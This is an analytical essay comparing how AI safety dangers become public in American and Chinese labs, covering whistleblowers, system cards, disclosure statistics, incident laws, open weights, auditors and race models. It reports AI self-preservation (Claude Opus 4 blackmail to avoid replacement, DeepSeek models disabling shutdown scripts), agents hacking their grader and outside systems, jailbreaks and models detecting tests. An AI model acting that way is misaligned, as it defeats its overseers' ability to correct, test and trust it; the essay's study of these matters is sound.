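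A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan has since tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic ingredients of a loss of human control, Thorbecke reports. This gave the public a new fact about dangerous models, which most of the named American employees did not. But anyone could download the models, and no company was trying to keep the results quiet. The study shows that Chinese scientists can publish alarming findings, but premise 4 is about findings that an employer wants to hide.

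### The missing resignations

There seems to be no widely known case of anyone resigning from a Chinese lab in protest over safety, or leaking a dangerous test result from one. English-language coverage could easily miss a quiet departure or a post that censors deleted within an hour.

Other information about Chinese labs has leaked. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long account on GitHub, an American code-sharing site where Chinese censors can't delete posts. The author alleged that a Huawei team had passed off models based on competitors' work as its own. Huawei's lab had just denied a similar claim from outside the company. In 2026 a transcript leaked of a closed investor meeting that Liang held in May. It showed how committed he is to building AI that matches human experts in every field (Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About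 AI*). Neither leak was a safety warning, and the second may have come from an investor. But if the Pangu author did work at Huawei, at least one Chinese lab employee has publicly, though anonymously, accused their employer of serious misconduct.

The absence of cases in which Chinese lab employees raised safety concerns means little until we know how many to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese labs have half as many people who could see a danger as American labs do, and that they are just as free to speak. The American record contains one clear leak of a technical concern before a model's release, about OpenAI's Astra, and about five people who resigned in 2026 and explained their worries publicly. We would then expect about 0.5 leaks and 2.5 resignations from China. If such events are independent and the expected number is m, the chance of seeing none is about e⁻ᵐ.

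| Event | American cases | Expected in China if equally free | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a technical concern before release | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Resignation with a public explanation | 5 | 2.5 | 8% |

The absence of leaks is therefore almost no evidence for premise 4, since we would probably see none even if Chinese staff were as free to speak as Americans. The absence of resignations is better evidence that something differs between the two countries. The 8% is too low, though, because resignations aren't independent. Benton spoke sooner because Coxon had, and staff in a country where nobody has gone first could stay silent for a long time without being unusually afraid.

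The numbers also can't show what causes the difference. Possible explanations include fear, a lack of alarm, weaker models, and non-compete agreements that make resigning in protest too expensive. Confidential interviews like those Gladstone AI held at American labs would help distinguish between these explanations, but Chinese employees would take a greater risk by agreeing to them.

### How much the official line permits

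Some people reply to premise 4 that Chinese researchers discuss AI risk far more openly than Americans assume. Official documents support this. Since 2024, a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator has warned that future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, discusses national standards that explicitly address catastrophic risks. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase for AI (DigiChina's *Forum*). In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival (reported by jacquesthibs).

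An employee who says that AI might escape human control is therefore repeating what the leadership has already said. This gives her cover she would not have on most political subjects, and it makes the literal version of premise 4 hard to defend.

Observers disagree about how much the official language means. DigiChina's contributors think it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and the Asia Society found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules. China Media Project warns Western researchers not to assume that Chinese views on safety are converging with theirs. Foreign visitors may also hear a selective account. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* cautions that the staff who spoke to the visiting group were doing their best to make a good impression. A Beijing newspaper then presented the visit as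 proof of Chinese innovation.

Chinese lab employees have cover to talk about the dangers of AI in general and of other countries' models in particular. In September the minister of state security warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An employee who reports that her own lab's model failed a test has no comparable protection, and the secrecy laws apply most directly to her.

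It may not extend to asking for a slowdown either. A Chinese employee who signed something like the American petition of July 2026 would contradict the foreign ministry as well as her employer. None of the Chinese insiders above has asked for a slowdown. Xu suggested going faster, Tang wants cooperation, and Liu has resigned himself to the race.

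## What American and Chinese companies publish about risks

An employee in the US or China who reveals that her lab's model failed a test takes a risk she doesn't need to take if the company publishes the result itself. Companies have told the public more about the faults of particular models than named whistleblowers have, so it matters which country's labs disclose more.

### What a system card contains and leaves out

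A system card usually describes how the developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon. It also covers how often the model refuses harmful requests and how it behaved when testers gave it a chance to deceive them. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what each company published about its tests for dangerous abilities. One of the fuller entries, on hacking, lists eight challenges that measure four skills, from reconnaissance to operational security (avoiding detection). It also notes which tools the model had, which matters because a model can look harmless when tested without any.

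Some system cards report alarming behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The Chinese technology outlet LeiTech asks whether such reports have become a marketing tactic, since Anthropic published this one at the model's launch and people now take apparent danger as proof of ability. A commercial motive affects which results a company is likely to publish, though it doesn't make them false. A company may gain from reporting that its model is dangerously clever, but it gains nothing from admitting that it cut a test short.

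A system card normally covers the version that customers get. The company can leave out how earlier versions behaved, or how many attempts it took to pass a test. Readers often can't tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it without reporting the results. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing before release in the system card, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results.

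California's SB 53 now makes some of this compulsory. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and says how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. For models they use only internally, they must send a summary of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't see those summaries. The lab in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, which kept its dangerous model in-house, would now have to tell the state something about the model but would not have to tell the public.

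### Two counts of Chinese disclosures

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 includes two widely circulated statistics about Chinese disclosure. Anthropic wrote that, as of the previous year, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper does not identify the 13 labs or the three that had published results, and the count was already months old when Anthropic used it.

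The other statistic, from the California research firm SemiAnalysis, is that Chinese developers published safety results for only 3.6% of their models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The middle two rows below are calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

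| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results for that model, but later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Apparently some safety disclosure, but no results for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Only nine of the 31 models had results by the time people could use them, so Thorbecke is too generous in describing the 3.6% as the share of releases "accompanied by" a safety report.

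In other ways, the figure may make Chinese labs look worse than they are. The count begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published tests for catastrophic risks. It also covers an average of 95 releases per company, so it must include many small or specialised models that nobody would expect to be dangerous. A count of each company's best models in 2026 alone would be more useful. The two statistics don't conflict, because a lab that published one result for one model counts fully in Anthropic's figure and hardly at all in SemiAnalysis's.

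Neither count measures how much testing the labs do. Chinese developers have to file and register a model before they offer it to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, compares this process to licensing and says it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. CAICT, a government research institute, also invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI. Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal about a model even if its developer has told the public nothing about it, although the filing tests are mostly unsuited to detecting whether a model can hack.

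At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries, including China, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek in late 2026

SemiAnalysis stopped counting just before several Chinese companies began to publish more. Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026, and its 81-page system card included independent tests of frontier risks. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such tests. The safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI tested the model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

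*Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to "defensive" content. On launch day, Tencent (2026) promised to release the system card and the model's weights "in the coming days". Customers could use the model before they could read about its risks, but those who waited for the weights may have had the card by then.

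Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. By publishing the numbers, Moonshot told the public that Chinese labs can now train a model that scores about 90% on this test. An outsider with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

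DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. Concordia AI tested for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and compared V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

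In testing, V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In the relevant tests without added guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down 40% of the time, and guardrails reduced this to 12%. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guardrails, so the worse figures apply to a determined attacker.

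A company that wanted only flattering results would probably not have agreed to these terms. But Concordia AI published its findings in late November, about three months after DeepSeek released this version, so customers had been using the model before they were available. The testers also used the same kind of interface as customers, so they could learn how the model behaves but not what DeepSeek had seen during training or whether anyone there had objected to the release.

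China Media Project calls Concordia AI well connected and accuses it of amplifying Beijing's promises about safety. It advises measuring those promises against unresolved safety failures. Fangcun AI provided a partial check on Concordia AI's results in October, when it tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told explicitly to allow it. The 39% is close to Concordia AI's 40%, which may be a coincidence because the models and tests differed, but nothing in these results suggests that the paid testers were more lenient.

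### How American labs compare

Nobody seems to have counted American releases as SemiAnalysis counted Chinese ones, so the 3.6% has no direct American equivalent. The closest is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares companies using evidence up to 8 November 2025. It put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest on disclosing risks. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, were in the same lower tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute judged that even the best performers lacked independent oversight.

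On the whole, American companies disclose risks better than Chinese ones, but only because of three companies. Judging by the 2025 evidence, if xAI or Meta had had the most capable model, an American lead would have given the public little more written information than a Chinese lead. SB 53 has since set a minimum level of disclosure for all of these American companies.

The leading American labs have also published safety information late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. None of these releases would have met SemiAnalysis's stricter test, which requires results to be published at or before launch.

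After Tencent's card and DeepSeek's outside assessment, the gap between the two countries is probably narrower than the statistics suggest, but a few weeks of good practice is too short a period to show that it will last. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke. Chinese disclosure would depend less on each company's goodwill if the law required publication, but the public would gain little if it required reports only to the state.

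### Duties to report an incident

A system card describes a model at release, but some dangers appear only when something goes wrong, either during testing before release or once the model is in use. Laws in the US and China require companies to report certain incidents, mostly in confidence.

| Rule | What a company must report | How fast | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
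| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The office's yearly reports |
| US securities rules | Cyber incidents that matter to investors, at listed companies | Four business days after the company decides that the incident matters | The SEC | The filing itself |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules (since November 2025) | Cyber incidents above set levels of harm | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other companies | Internet regulator and other authorities | No general duty to publish |

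China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules concern harm to networks and data. A model that tries to deceive its developers without damaging any network would not clearly count. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which are more relevant but bind companies less firmly than a law.

The American rules cover dangers specific to AI, but narrowly. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

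The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the worst publicly known AI incident, yet under these definitions a company in either country might legally have kept it quiet. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei notes, so SB 53 would cover it only if it counted as deceiving the developer. The agents did try to hack into the program that graded them, which might qualify, but they were taking part in an evaluation, and lawyers could argue about whether it was meant to provoke that behaviour. A similar attack in China might not have had to be reported either, because the damage could have been below the reporting threshold.

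The public may learn little even from the reports that companies file. California will combine the incidents into an anonymous summary, and if there are only two or three a year, officials will have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying anyone. But the law also requires a way for members of the public to report incidents, so a company whose systems were attacked by a model could report the attack to the state directly.

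### Who revealed the break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026. At least four weeks later, on 26 August, METR, an evaluator with access, published a report on how the models had behaved. Amodei relies on that report when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. The press revealed that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring.

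Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored evidence that the targets were real, but had not tried to conceal what they did. British government testers reported a separate case.

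CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). In a little over two months, the public learned that four American companies had the same kind of problem. The timing suggests that the news about OpenAI led other labs to check their own records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew.

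This is strong evidence that dangers from American frontier AI can become public without a whistleblower. But all these incidents had a victim outside the lab. Hugging Face had its own records and reasons to talk, so OpenAI could not have counted on its silence. When a model deceives its testers inside a lab, there is no outside victim to report it. Disclosure may therefore work worst for dangers that only employees can see.

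No Chinese lab seems to have announced a comparable break-in, but that can't count in their favour until there is reason to think they would have disclosed one.

### Open weights as a substitute for insiders

Outsiders have already found dangers in open-weight models by testing them, so the public learned of these dangers without anyone at Z.ai or DeepSeek having to take a risk. CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, though GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. In an earlier CAISI test, which Anthropic cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when testers used a well-known jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

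Chinese researchers have made similar discoveries, including in the Fudan-linked lab's study of five open-weight models. According to the newsletter Import AI, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a roughly 100-page report, and its findings resembled those of Western labs.

Many of these tests don't need the weights. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI both worked through an interface, and *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, 2026) evaluates closed American models alongside Chinese ones. But a company that controls the interface can close a tester's account or change the model during the test. Its safeguards may also hide what the model could do without them. With the weights, researchers can remove the safeguards, retrain the model to find its worst behaviour, and repeat each other's work on the same version.

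Access to the weights may also help researchers deal with models that recognise tests, a problem that weakens all outside testing. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Concordia AI saw this often in its shutdown tests and advises caution about those results, and Fangcun AI gives a similar warning about its own results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or may play along with an obviously artificial story. Researchers who can look inside the model can try to find and suppress that recognition, which a customer can't do.

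This route would narrow if China's best models stayed private. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. Stanford HAI, a university institute, sees no guarantee that the Chinese state will keep supporting open weights. But an October 2026 edition of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* argued that China's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight models.

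If a lab withholds a model's weights but sells access, outsiders can still run many of the tests above. If it keeps the model for its own use or the state's, they can run none, and only employees and officials know what the model does. Premise 4 then becomes important, because a frightened employee can't rely on an outside team to find the same fault. Withholding the weights also keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, so a lab can have good safety reasons for a decision that leaves the public knowing less.

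American frontier models are closed, so outsiders depend more on what the companies allow. American employees would have to speak up more often than Chinese ones to make up for this.

### Evaluators and auditors inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could supply some of what insiders know without anyone breaking a contract. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of evaluators from METR or a similar organisation, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have heard the two employees' warning about monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face.

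That depends on staff feeling free to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR makes such conversations look risky.

Whether the evaluators' warnings reach the public also depends on what they may publish. Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But American bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its depositors did not know about them. There was a good reason for the secrecy, since publicity can start a run. Labs could similarly argue that publishing a weakness in their security would help thieves. An evaluator under such rules would inform the company and perhaps the government, but not the public.

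The US government has asked for less than embedded evaluators. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

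The list includes Meta and xAI, the two American companies that had disclosed least, so even weak audits could reveal something new about them. But an auditor who visits occasionally depends on the company for the next contract and sees less than an evaluator who works on site. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud, employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, although auditors had a professional duty to examine the accounts.

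Much will depend on the terms of the companies' contracts with auditors. DeepSeek's agreement with Concordia AI offers a minimum standard for comparison: a fee fixed in advance, no veto for the company, and a published result. An American auditor working on those terms, with access to training records and staff, could tell the public far more than Concordia AI could. An auditor who reports only to the board would leave an employee with the same choice as before.

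## How a close race changes what is reported

Whether the public learns about a danger may depend on how far ahead the leader is, as well as on which country leads. A lab that expects a rival to overtake it next month has little time to test a model and a lot to lose by publishing a bad result.

### A lead as time to spare

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that a comfortable American lead would leave room for caution. If Chinese labs were level or close behind, it expects companies in both countries would release models faster and skip prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

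Amodei said in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own models safe. He wanted export controls to provide much of the lead because, he said, the more a country relies on speeding up, the less time it has to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be futile. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that every month of lead would matter for safety and that a tight race would bring the greatest risks.

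Raschka estimates that the margin was 93 days in early December 2026. Using a quarter of it, as in Amodei's example, would provide about three weeks.

Anthropic and Amodei were talking about safety work. They did not say that a lead would also make labs more open, but it is a natural inference, since a company with time to fix a fault can admit it more easily.

The rival claim is that trying to stay ahead makes the race closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would create uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Beijing responded by speeding up, American labs would have to use their lead to stay ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum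 grows for safety slowdown* reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. People who believe they must win have a reason to hide any test result that could cause a delay.

Both claims could be right. A two-year lead might be safe to have and dangerous to pursue.

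### The gap in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ. Each also picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

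A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

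With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because it can also expect 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) if it loses. If the gap doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the gap stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The formulas also give the average chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. This table uses μ = 1.5.

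| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous here, and so do more rivals, partly because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. Teams that don't know even their own capability cut fewer corners, because they can't tell whether doing so would win them the race. But when enmity is low, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, as in the last row.

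The model supports the claim about margins, but the margin it uses is the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. If the two best labs are both American and nearly level, a wide American lead over China wouldn't make the leader any safer.

The teams in the model also have nothing to report, because they already know the odds of disaster. The information that can make matters worse is about capability. But many safety results contain information about both risk and capability. A lab that announces that its AI can break into well-defended networks warns the public but also tells rivals how far behind they are.

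### What rivals learn about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. When the two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, so making capabilities public often reduces the risk.

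The researchers illustrate this with the arms race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented some of that race. The launch of Sputnik shows the opposite danger, since it publicly revealed a small gap and the space race followed. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't prove the model right.

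Frontier AI today resembles the Sputnik case for released models, whose test scores are public and close. It is more like the missile case for unreleased models, because neither side knows what the other has.

A wide gap can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related result by Stafford and co-authors, that a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A large American lead might then make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less careful, in which case Chinese staff would be the most likely to witness an accident.

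*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played such a race in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor the players' attitudes to risk made a significant difference to their choices, so the experiment didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance.

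When they then looked for other patterns, the most reliable was that players chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so. Players also tended to be safer when ahead, but only if both players had just chosen safely, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. The estimates suggest that players who had just made an unsafe move were slightly less safe when ahead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that leaders become careful, and somewhat better evidence that carelessness spreads. It did not test whether leaders disclose safety warnings, because players had no bad news to publish or hide.

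*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what firms know about a rival's actions, which is closer to reporting. In its model, two firms keep advancing a technology that becomes riskier as it improves, and either can stop for good and keep its profits. Past some point, each prefers to stop if the other does too. If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, the race has a definite limit, because the firm that stops knows the other will see it and follow. Both may continue until disaster is certain if the news travels too slowly, or if each has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

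More transparency can also backfire, because it tempts each firm to delay stopping until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. But the model is still a reason to want reports that a rival can believe. Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. An embedded evaluator who could confirm that a lab had slowed down would help test that answer.

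### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's policy shows that safety effort and openness can move in opposite directions under competition. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training a sufficiently powerful model if it could not be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

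Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains narrower promises. Anthropic will delay development and release if it has, or will very soon have, a model roughly able to replace its own researchers or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This promise holds until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make the same argument, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. In situations the policy doesn't list, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't commit to it.

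Anthropic has promised in writing to use a lead for safety by delaying while it is ahead, but the lead has to be Anthropic's own. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, the promise wouldn't apply if OpenAI were only a month behind Anthropic.

The February rewrite also introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish, with redactions, whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own account. It also warns that other labs may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Anthropic cited competition as a reason to promise less caution, but it promised more disclosure at the same time. So a lab that tests less under competitive pressure won't necessarily report less.

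The July version made a smaller change in the other direction. Anthropic had promised to share the full reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Others with regular clearance still get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says that as the company grows, some information is too sensitive to share widely. By the earlier arithmetic, 200 people is still a large group of potential whistleblowers, but fewer employees would now read about a fault described only in the redacted passages.

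### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies should gain nothing by withholding unflattering facts about themselves if customers are sceptical. Suppose that labs' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each lab can prove its score at no cost, and that everyone knows each lab has one. If customers assumed that silent labs scored 50, the average, every lab above 50 would publish. The remaining silent labs would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can assume that any silent lab has the lowest possible score.

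Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that publishing can harm the publisher, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose the harm to a lab is equivalent to losing 20 points. A lab with score t then gets t − 20 if it publishes. If every lab below t stays silent, customers rate them at t/2 on average. The two values are equal at t = 40, so labs that score below 40 stay silent. A harm of 10 points would silence 20% of labs, 30 points would silence 60%, and at 50 points nobody would publish. Silence is still a bad sign, but customers can no longer tell whether a silent lab's result was terrible or mediocre.

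Publishing a safety test probably hurts a lab's competitive position more when the race is close. A rival two years behind would still be far behind after learning from the test, but a rival three months behind might learn enough to catch up. A lab that doesn't publish is also more likely to lose customers in a close race, because they can more easily switch to a similar model from a lab that does. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

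Suppose a lab finds that its unreleased model can switch off the software that monitors it. If the lab publishes this finding, rivals can check their own models for the same fault without paying for the research. Attackers might learn from it, and a regulator might ask for a delay. But the result also shows that the model is capable, which could attract customers and investors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes that firms in a research race may reveal progress to show their strength or persuade rivals to give up. A lab therefore has more reason to report an alarming ability in its model than an embarrassing mistake of its own, such as leaving the monitoring off.

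The lab can also stay silent without looking guilty if outsiders don't know it ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty is enough to let companies hide bad news, even when publishing costs nothing. Readers of DeepSeek's v3.2 system card faced the same uncertainty. California's requirement to summarise risk assessments reduces it, since readers know that an assessment should exist. An outside evaluator who can confirm the result also makes an honest report more believable.

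Research on ordinary companies finds that competition can increase or reduce disclosure. Ali, Klasa and Yeung found in 2014 that American companies in industries with few large competitors tended to disclose less. Xi Li found in 2010 that companies facing a greater threat from new entrants disclosed more, while those facing more rivalry from existing competitors disclosed less. Huang, Jennings and Yu reported in 2017 that managers issued fewer profit forecasts after the United States cut import tariffs and exposed their companies to more foreign competition. That study is the closest of the three to a race with Chinese labs, but it examined profit forecasts, which are very different from reports of failed safety tests.

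Competition can also affect outside testers. Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that New York State garages that test vehicle emissions were more likely to pass cars when they had more competitors nearby, presumably because drivers could take their cars elsewhere. Auditors of AI labs could become more lenient in the same way if the labs choose who audits them.

### American rivals or Chinese ones

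The best-known case of shortened testing dates from April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety tests. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called the approach reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

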